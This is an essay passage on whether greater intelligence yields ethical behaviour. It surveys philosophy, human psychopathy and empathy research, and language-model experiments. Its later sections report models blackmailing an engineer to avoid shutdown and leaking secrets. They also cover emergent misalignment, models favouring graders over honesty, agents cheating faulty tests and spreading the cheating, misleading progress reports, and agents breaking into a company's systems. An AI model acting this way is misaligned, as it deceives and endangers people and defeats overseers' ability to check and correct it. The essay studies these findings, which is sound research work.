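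Petersen makes a more ambitious argument, which doesn't assume that moral truths motivate anyone. He starts by observing that a goal like "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves many questions open, including whether staples count and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if there is no paper left for it to hold. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its goal was.

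Hume's view seems to rule out a machine correcting its own goal. If the machine uses some standard to correct it, that standard seems to have been its real goal already, and if it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen replies that the machine could adjust its ideas about what to pursue and its beliefs about the world until they fit together. People seem to do something like this when they work out what they really want from life.

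Petersen then argues from coherence to ethics. Because software can be copied and split, a superintelligence would find no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its project. It would want these successors to respect its goals, and would see that it was itself a successor of the people who built it. It would therefore ask why they wanted paperclips, and make useful ones. It would find no sharp line between its designers and other people either, so it would try to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

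The early steps are the strongest, because a machine that filled the universe with unusable paperclips would have badly misunderstood its instructions. But understanding what your makers wanted doesn't make you want it. A person can understand that human desires evolved because they led to more children, and still use contraception. The blurred line between a machine and its copies gives it a reason to care about beings that share its goals, but most people wouldn't share them.

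Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical at only about 30%. He doesn't calculate the figure, but a low number makes sense for an argument that depends on many steps. Five independent claims that are each 80% likely have only about a one-in-three chance of all being true. He also accepts that the argument might not apply to a simple enough goal, such as making as many objects as possible of an exact alloy, shape and size.

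In *Fully autonomous AI* (2019), Wolfhart Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well change its final goal as it develops. Even a goal stated in exact technical language depends on scientific theories that could be wrong. A machine instructed to collect phlogiston, the substance early chemists thought burning things gave off, would have to decide what to do when it learned that phlogiston doesn't exist. An AI that understood itself would also know that it had a goal, and that people usually adopt goals for the sake of something they value. It might then ask what its own goal was for, and drop it if it found no good answer.

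If a superintelligence could choose its own principles, it would be unlikely to remain a paperclip machine or a loyal servant permanently. That ability wouldn't make it good, and Totschnig leaves open whether its principles would include respect for human beings.

The Ethics Blog (2022), from Uppsala University, suspects that Totschnig is still projecting human self-images onto AI. His future machine reconsiders its purpose when it learns more about the world, much as a thoughtful person might. The suspicion seems fair, because a machine could know that people look for reasons behind their goals without being motivated to look for a reason behind its own.

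### A machine that was right about ethics

Even a superintelligence that discovered the moral truth and acted on it might do things that people would hate. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which only pleasure and suffering matter morally. A machine that acted on this would have strong reasons to turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so the machine would kill us all. Bostrom considers a compromise in which designers who could still choose the machine's values would have it reserve the Milky Way for humans and animals and use the other hundred billion galaxies to produce pleasure.

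Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that view. They say extinction might not involve harming anyone. Dung says that if our extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it.

Other possibilities are less drastic. An article in the online magazine Mindplex compares a superintelligence to an imagined anthropologist who visits a tribe that sacrifices children, and who may call in the police despite the elders' protests. The superintelligence studies human morality and notices that our respect for conscious life leaves out the animals we eat. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, the Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold point out that we want machines to be more ethical than we are for safety, and ask whether AI would have to police our values.

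Even if we hated what the machine did, it might be right, as abolitionists were when slave owners hated them. We might be unable to tell, because a machine that had found a moral truth beyond our understanding and one that had made a terrible mistake could propose the same plan and defend it equally well. Anyone who wants the three-premise argument to show that humanity would be safe therefore needs a fourth premise, that acting on the moral truth wouldn't harm human beings.

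### What argument can settle

Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures a machine's final goal as a point that may move as the machine reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could settle almost anywhere. If every superintelligence would discover the moral truth and follow it, the point could settle in only one place. It might also have a handful of possible resting places, in which case developers would need to find out which ones are good for people and start the machine's goal close enough to one of those.

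Philosophical argument is good at testing whether intelligence must lead to ethics. Nobody has found a contradiction in the idea of a brilliant planner that doesn't care about anyone, so we can't rely on intelligence alone to make a machine good. How likely companies are to build such a planner is a separate question. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum essay, criticizes writers on AI risk for treating the possibility of such a planner as if it showed that one is likely.

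*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) considers other reasons why machines might usually turn out to be kind. A machine might treat us well because it benefits from doing so, because it has a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it values our welfare for its own sake. The paper concludes that each of these is either insufficient or unlikely to arise unless people deliberately design for it.

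Dung draws his evidence from current methods. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get more reward, and this works with many kinds of reward. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle indefinitely because circling earned points. But he leaves open whether developers could use any reward to train a system that handles the full range of complex real-world tasks. If they couldn't, the training that makes a machine superintelligent would also limit the goals it could have.

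## What studies of people show about intelligence, empathy and morality

Dung imagines a professor of ethics who gives sound advice and follows none of it, and there are studies of how real ethics professors behave. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed several hundred American academics. About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists reported eating some at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy, and that difference is small enough to be due to chance. Long practice in moral reasoning seems to have been associated much more with people's opinions about eating meat than with whether they ate it.

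People are the only highly intelligent beings anyone has studied at length. If intelligence, empathy and moral behavior always occurred together in people, that would be some reason to expect them together in a machine.

### Are callous people less intelligent?

Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that people have to varying degrees, including callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsiveness. In prisons, it is usually measured with a checklist of 20 traits. A trained rater scores each trait from 0 to 2 after interviewing the person and reviewing their records. A total of 30 or more counts as high.

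The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley listed "good intelligence" among the marks of a psychopath in 1941, and films have since made the brilliant psychopath a familiar figure. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) combined 48 samples with 10,313 people to test this "evil genius" idea and its opposite, that people manipulate others because they aren't clever enough to succeed honestly. They found support for neither. The correlations of intelligence with psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a scheming cynicism) all lay between −.05 and .03, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that two things have no tendency to rise or fall together.

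That analysis left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, among whom high psychopathy is much more common. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) included them. It covers 94 studies of 46,784 people, some of whom were assessed for related disorders instead of psychopathy. The correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was −.07, which means that someone more psychopathic than about 84% of people would score, on average, one IQ point below the mean. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) reports almost the same correlation, −.075, from 34,253 people.

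When Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues separated the traits behind the overall score, charm and manipulation went with slightly higher intelligence (.14), while callousness and lack of remorse went with slightly lower intelligence (−.16). So the coldness that people worry about in machines is a little less common among clever people. The difference is only about two IQ points on the same comparison, and a great many people are still both clever and callous.

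Michels also pooled the original data from seven studies, with 966 people in all, and found a much stronger correlation of −.32. This result is hard to interpret because most of the seven studies showed a correlation of only about −.1 on their own, and pooling groups with different averages can produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them.

Intelligence is linked to better behaviour. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues cite research in which people with low intelligence scores were more likely to commit crimes than people with high scores. But intelligent people usually have better-paid alternatives to burglary and may be harder to catch, so staying out of prison is weak evidence that they care about potential victims.

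Individuals also matter more than averages in showing whether high intelligence *can* go with little concern for others. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) compared 178 prisoners who had high psychopathy scores with 289 who had low ones. The average IQ was 100 in the high-psychopathy group and 99 in the low-psychopathy group, and the highest IQ in the high-psychopathy group was 137. The men with high psychopathy nonetheless reported less sympathy for people in trouble.

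### Understanding people without caring about them

Many psychologists believe that psychopathic people lack affective empathy but have normal cognitive empathy. In this view, they can recognize another person's fear without being troubled by it.

There is some good evidence for this. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people see photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is feeling. Flórez and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, gave the test to prisoners and found no reliable relation between their total psychopathy scores and how well they did. Radecki and colleagues used a questionnaire with separate scales for seeing things from other people's point of view and feeling sympathy for them. The high-psychopathy group scored lower on both, but only the difference in sympathy remained once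 the researchers allowed for the overlap between the scales.

*Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies of 5,328 people from the general population. Psychopathy correlated at −.35 with affective empathy, which was much stronger than any of its overall correlations with intelligence. Machiavellianism correlated at −.29 with affective empathy but only −.09 with cognitive empathy.

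These figures come mostly from questionnaires, which is a serious weakness. Someone who ticks "I don't care much about other people's feelings" on an empathy scale will probably tick something similar on a psychopathy scale, so the two scores will be correlated partly because the questions overlap. People are also poor judges of their own ability to read others.

Results from performance tests are less clear-cut. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies in which 7,463 people had to work out what someone else thought, felt or intended. More psychopathic people did slightly worse, with a correlation of −.13. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) reports that two other meta-analyses found reductions in both cognitive and affective empathy, with affective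 empathy only slightly more reduced. Cognitive empathy in psychopathy is therefore better described as "largely spared" than as "intact".

Psychopathic people may not lack empathy at all. In *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?*, Larsen, McLaren and colleagues (2025) reviewed 66 studies that used the checklist and found that 89% of the 1,672 reported results were not statistically significant. This casts doubt on treating a high checklist score as proof that someone feels nothing for others. But counting non-significant results can hide a small real difference. The 66 studies had fewer than 90 people each on average, while Song and colleagues calculate that it takes about 390 people to reliably detect an effect of the size they found. However, Larsen and colleagues found that the studies with more statistical power had, if anything, a higher share of null results.

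The evidence fits a modest reduction in concern better than an absence of it. Even a modest reduction separates the two kinds of empathy to some extent, and autism may separate them in the other direction. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026) describes autistic people as often having trouble working out what others feel but being as moved by it as anyone else, though it notes that neither pattern is consistent.

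### Damasio's patients

Even if intelligence doesn't require empathy, it might still require feeling of some kind. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued this in *Descartes' Error* (1994), based largely on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio had a patient he called Elliot, who had been a successful businessman until surgeons removed a brain tumour along with some damaged tissue. Afterwards, Elliot's IQ was still well above average, his memory was good, and he did well on tests of moral reasoning and of finding solutions to social problems. But he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort a pile of documents. He lost his job, then his savings in a venture with a disreputable partner, and went through two divorces. He also told Damasio that pictures of burning houses and drowning people no longer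 moved him as they once had.

Another patient with similar damage had to choose between two dates for his next appointment. For almost half an hour he listed reasons for and against each one, including other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio finally suggested the second date, the patient agreed at once.

Damasio argued that experience attaches feelings to options. The thought of a risky investment makes you uneasy because you have lost money on similar ones, so you drop it without calculating every consequence. He called these feelings "somatic markers", from the Greek word for body, because he thought they depended on bodily changes such as a tightening stomach. A patient without them can reason about each option but has trouble telling which ones matter.

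### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara designed a card game to reproduce this trouble in the laboratory. In *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994), players start with $2,000 in play money and take 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Players win money on every card, but some cards also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the players which decks are best or when the game will end.

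| Decks | Win on each card | Total penalties in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | $250 lost |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | $250 gained |

Healthy players tried all four decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to A and B, even though they lost money.

A second experiment, in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997), measured tiny changes in sweating. Before healthy players could tell the experimenters what was wrong with the bad decks, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat when about to reach for one. The six patients never showed this anticipatory sweating. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

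If this is right, unconscious feelings guided the healthy players before conscious reasoning did. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004), in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, suspected that the experimenters had asked vague questions, so they ran the game with healthy players and asked for much more detail, such as how much each deck would win or lose on average. Players who were choosing well could nearly always report enough to justify their choices. Conscious knowledge could therefore explain their success, and might also have caused the sweating.

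Maia and McClelland pointed out that decks A and B begin with several large wins and no penalties, so every sensible player prefers them at first and has to change their mind later. The patients may have done badly just because they had trouble making that change. In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-Making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage in Humans*, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) moved some of the penalties to the start of the decks. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people.

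Bechara and his colleagues replied that somatic markers may be conscious, and that some patients chose badly even though they knew which choices were better. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but patients could also behave this way because they have difficulty abandoning an old preference, so the game doesn't show that good decisions depend on bodily feelings.

Less feeling can even be an advantage. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005), players had 20 chances to bet a dollar on a coin toss that paid $2.50 for a win and nothing for a loss. Each bet returned $1.25 on average, so it made sense to bet every time. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in about 84% of rounds. Healthy players bet in only about 58%, often declining to bet after a loss, and ended up with less money.

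### What sort of feeling competence might need

Elliot is good evidence that a high score on an intelligence test isn't enough to run a life. He seems to have lost a quick way of telling which options are worth having. People rely heavily on feelings for this, but the delivery company's planning program uses a formula that scores each plan, and it won't spend half an hour on an appointment unless that raises the score. Patients like Elliot therefore don't show that a highly competent mind must have feelings, though some people draw that conclusion, and Damasio has since proposed building something like feelings into machines.

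Even if competence required feelings, those feelings wouldn't have to be about other people. Dread of losing your own money would steer you away from deck A. A con artist may feel plenty of greed, pride and fear of arrest but very little for the victims. Damasio's cases therefore give little reason to think that a superintelligence would have to be empathetic.

Feeling may matter more when people first learn morality. *Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic mental abilities but lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike Elliot, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning, as if they had never learned the rules he still knew. This fits Railton's suggestion that sensitivity to ethics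 and other kinds of learning develop together, at least in children. But the study covered only two people, and early brain damage can disrupt a child's life in many ways.

Brain-imaging studies give little support to the idea that psychopathic people are born with a version of this damage. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of the wider region and found mostly no relationship with psychopathy.

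### Does empathy make people moral?

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent much of his career arguing that empathy produces a genuine wish to help others, but he also showed that it can make people unfair. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson, Klein and colleagues, 1995), participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a terminal illness who was waiting for a drug to make her life more comfortable. The experimenters asked some participants to stay objective and others to imagine how Sheri felt. All of them could then move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer.

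Of the participants who had imagined Sheri's feelings, 73% moved her up the waiting list, compared with 33% of those who had tried to stay objective. Sheri was fictional, but the participants believed that moving her up would make other sick children wait longer.

In another experiment in the same paper, participants assigned two strangers to a rewarding task or an unpleasant one. Those who felt empathy for one stranger were more likely to give that person the better task, but they agreed with the other participants that this was less fair and less moral. Empathy had given them a second motive that competed with fairness, and Batson and his colleagues concluded that the two motives are independent.

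Paul Bloom, another psychologist, uses the Sheri Summers experiment in *Against Empathy* (2016). By empathy he means feeling what you think other people feel. He compares it to a spotlight, which lights up one sick child and leaves thousands of others in the dark. It also tends to fall on people who are attractive, nearby or similar to ourselves, and anger on behalf of a victim can lead to cruelty towards whoever is blamed. Bloom recommends relying instead on reasoning and on compassion, which means wanting others to do well without sharing their pain. A doctor who stays calm, for example, can help frightened patients better than one who shares their panic.

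Lack of empathy is also a poor guide to who will be violent. *The (Non)Relation Between Empathy and Aggression* (Vachon, Lynam and Johnson, 2014), a meta-analysis that Bloom cites, found that differences in empathy account for only about 1% of the differences in aggression between people.

One reply to Bloom is that people have some control over their empathy. The psychologist Jamil Zaki argues that they often choose whether to empathise, and that they can widen their empathy as well as narrow it. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, examined the common finding that people feel less for eight suffering children than for one. The effect appeared only when participants expected to be asked for money. This suggests that people suppress their feelings when they expect caring to cost them money, so the failure isn't entirely due to empathy's insensitivity to numbers.

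Batson's choice of measure is more awkward for Bloom. Batson asked people how sympathetic, compassionate and tender they felt, not whether they shared someone's pain, and those feelings are very close to the compassion that Bloom wants to keep. If they count as compassion, the experiment shows that compassion can be unfair too, and replacing empathy with it won't remove the unfairness. That requires reasoning about fairness, which helps only someone who cares whether things are fair.

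Bloom is right that empathy alone doesn't make anyone just. But his ideal person still cares about others, so his book doesn't support the claim that a mind with no concern for anyone would behave well. Adding empathy to a machine might not be enough to make it just either, because a machine moved by whichever user was pleading with it could treat everyone else badly.

### Why people are a poor sample

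All these studies are of humans, whose brains are shaped by similar genes and by long childhoods in which other people feed, protect and correct them. Even a strong correlation between intelligence and empathy wouldn't show that one produces the other, because a healthy childhood might help both. The studies also cover a narrow range of intelligence. An IQ of 137 is high for a person, but we can learn little about a superintelligence from people who score that high.

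Some clever people have little concern for others, which shows that the combination is possible but not how likely it is in machines. Radecki and colleagues put the rate of high psychopathy at about 1.2% of adults, but that rate depends on human genes and upbringing, so it can't be used as the chance that a superintelligence would be callous.

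## What experiments on language models show about ability and conduct

Language models are in some ways a better sample than people. The first superintelligence may well descend from them, and researchers can copy a model, train the copy on bad advice and compare the two, which nobody could do with a person. They can also give dozens of models the same tests and see whether the more capable ones behave better.

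### Do abler models behave better?

An early comparison suggested that whether more capable models do better on safety tests depends on what the tests measure. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve *benchmarks* (standard sets of questions or tasks) in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and medicine. They then checked whether higher-scoring models also did better on safety benchmarks.

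More capable models scored much higher on ETHICS, a benchmark that tests knowledge of right and wrong in everyday situations. The correlation between capability and score was .82. More capable models did worse on two benchmarks that measured how models behave. In MACHIAVELLI, a model plays text adventure games that offer chances to gain power and harm other characters. The correlation between capability and good behaviour was −.50, though scores varied little between models. The other benchmark measured sycophancy, which here means repeating the user's own opinion back to them. The correlation between capability and avoiding sycophancy was −.67, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

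Later studies have mostly found a similar split. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models' verdicts on whom a self-driving car should save in a crash are closer to human verdicts and vary less. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest under pressure to lie. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports that, among nine models given misleading nudges, the more capable ones were much less likely to give in on questions of fact (−.78), but capability made no difference on moral questions (.03). This may be partly because the models answered the moral questions barely better than chance even without a nudge, but models that were highly confident in their moral answers also gave in.

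Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Among 21 models, those that scored higher on academic knowledge behaved somewhat worse (−.44), but in a larger group of 40 the relationship was much weaker (−.16). Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. Models with similar capability scores behaved differently depending on which company had made them, so developers' choices may matter a good deal.

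*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about .10 between a model's safety and its rating on a popular leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both rated highly, but Gemini was among the least safe models and Claude among the safer ones. Newer models show much the same pattern. On the human rights scenarios in *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

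There are good reasons to doubt all these scores. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks that supposedly measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models quite differently, and rankings on ethics benchmarks followed capability more closely than each other. In one popular test of bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is then asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model might miss this because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

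Scores can also make more capable models look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues point out that AgentHarm, which tests whether models will carry out harmful tasks, counts failed attempts as safe. A more capable model can therefore get a worse score than a less capable one even if it is no more willing to do harm.

Even so, if greater intelligence reliably improved conduct, newer and more capable models should behave noticeably better, especially since developers have also been trying to make them safer. The clearest improvement, however, is in their knowledge of what people consider right.

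### Emergent misalignment

Retraining copies of a single model is more informative than comparing different models, which differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show why one behaves worse than another.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model extra training on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for help with code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the model was then asked about other things, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases like this, where narrow training on bad examples leads to bad conduct in unrelated areas.

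Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Copies of GPT-4o trained on wrong answers in any one subject became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

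The same thing happened when the team trained o3-mini by giving it higher rewards for wrong answers instead of using written examples. It also happened to a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the bad examples can't have worked only by undoing safety training.

Training a language model on bad advice can greatly increase its share of misaligned answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised that share from 0% to 41% in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a rise from under 5% to over 40% in the much smaller OLMo 3 7B after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education.

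Emergent misalignment is also erratic. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce it in which only 2 of 12 downloadable models became consistently misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the rates drop significantly when the format changes between advice and coding. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples had different lengths.

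Even training on harmless data can cause some misalignment. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports 5.9% misaligned answers after training on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Some of the effect may therefore come from training on anything odd, though that is unlikely to explain rates of 40%. Controls provide better evidence about the cause. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of bad examples. For 12 of the sets, they also trained copies on the same questions with good answers, and those copies showed almost no misalignment. Domingues and colleagues also found that two models with the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

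Training a model on bad advice about brakes can make it recommend robbing banks, plausibly because pretraining on human writing teaches it to imitate many kinds of character, and the bad examples strengthen the nasty ones. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger after the bad training, which they called a "toxic persona". Boosting this pattern made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made misaligned copies behave better. Some of the models that could reason in writing described themselves as having a "bad boy persona".

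A few thousand examples can drastically change a neural network's conduct while it continues to write coherent answers. This helps Armstrong's case for the orthogonality thesis against critics who could say that a neural network has no separate goal for anyone to swap. On the other hand, the result gives some support to Railton's suggestion that sensitivity to facts and sensitivity to ethics are connected, since training models to be wrong about cars also made them worse towards people. The connection doesn't seem very strong, because the damage is easy to undo. When the OpenAI team gave the model trained on insecure code about 200 good examples, its misalignment disappeared.

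### Asking a chatbot to be cruel or kind

Prompting alone can make a chatbot behave badly. Roshni Lulla, a psychology researcher at the University of Southern California, prompts chatbots to take on the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, to see whether they then behave like people with these traits. *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article by Crable from the university, reports that this takes only a little prompting, and that the chatbots often develop dark traits beyond the ones in the prompt. Prompts that push hard in the opposite direction have much less effect. Lulla says they make a chatbot less empathetic than one might expect and leave it "kind of neutral".

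Lulla's work illustrates that the same chatbot, with the same abilities, can treat people very differently depending on a few lines of text. It does not establish that cruelty comes more naturally to these systems than kindness. Lulla uses chatbots that companies have already released to the public, presumably after training them to be considerate, so a prompt that asks for more consideration may have little left to change. A chatbot that plays a psychopath on request is also following instructions, which is different from being callous unprompted. The article gives no rates, so it is hard to tell how large the difference between the two kinds of prompt is.

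### Pleasing the grader

Developers often reward a model in training based on scores from an automated *grader*. The model might therefore learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. As long as both lead to the same behavior, nobody can tell by watching the model which one it has learned.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research devised a test of whether a model follows what it believes the grader rewards or what it believes its developer prefers. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other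 copy's documents stated the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

With an earlier version of the model, the copy whose documents said the grader rewards finishing the task broke the promise 40% of the time, and the copy whose documents said the grader rewards honesty broke it 24% of the time. With a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

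The team also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training continued, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. The models showed little or no change when the documents set users against developers and left out the grader. This suggests that they weren't just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

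The researchers also quote some striking transcripts, which they admit are hand-picked. In one, a user asks for an odd number, but a note attached to the request shows that the grader rewards even numbers, and the model gives an even one.

These versions of o3 were never released, and safety training might have changed the result. The finding is still worrying, because a model that keeps its promises only when it expects a grader to reward honesty may stop keeping them when nobody is grading. It also gives some reason to doubt that a machine will learn ethics as its abilities grow, since the same training made o3 both more capable and more attentive to the grader.

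Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar problem in everyday work, where AI systems' reports convince reviewers that the systems have achieved something when they haven't, occasionally even when the reviewer has instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. This is one researcher's experience, but it is what one would expect if training had rewarded work that looks good.

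### Cheating that spreads

All these experiments test one model at a time, but companies increasingly use teams of *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads through such teams.

In one experiment, each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty, so correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Agents could also cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. When they worked alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94%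 cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats that an agent could see:

| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44% cheated | 9% cheated | 17% cheated |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna cheated 44% of the time in teams even with no cheat in view, compared with 7% for agents working alone. This is probably because the team instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

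Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Warnings worked better. In one set of teams with a single cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after two warnings. A warning was much less effective if the system had already accepted the cheat.

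Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That is encouraging, but Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The experiments are also narrow, since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Still, they show that a model's conduct can change drastically with its teammates while its abilities and training stay the same, so good behaviour when working alone is weak evidence of good behaviour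 in a team. At least one serious case has occurred outside such experiments. Chan and colleagues report that in 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents went beyond their assigned task and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### Good training that carries over

Good examples can perhaps make a model better in many areas, just as a few thousand bad ones can make it worse. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of extra training tried on one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4. Before that training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

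They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but this lowered the rate surprisingly little, to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, so the reasons seem to have mattered more than the demonstration of the right choice.

In another training set, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI gave them careful advice. Training on these examples brought misbehaviour close to zero, matching the best training on temptations for the AI with about one twenty-eighth as much data. It also improved the model's results on a broader audit of its conduct, whereas training on temptations had improved scores on similar tests but had little effect elsewhere.

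The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude wrote the examples and rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. With a large set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

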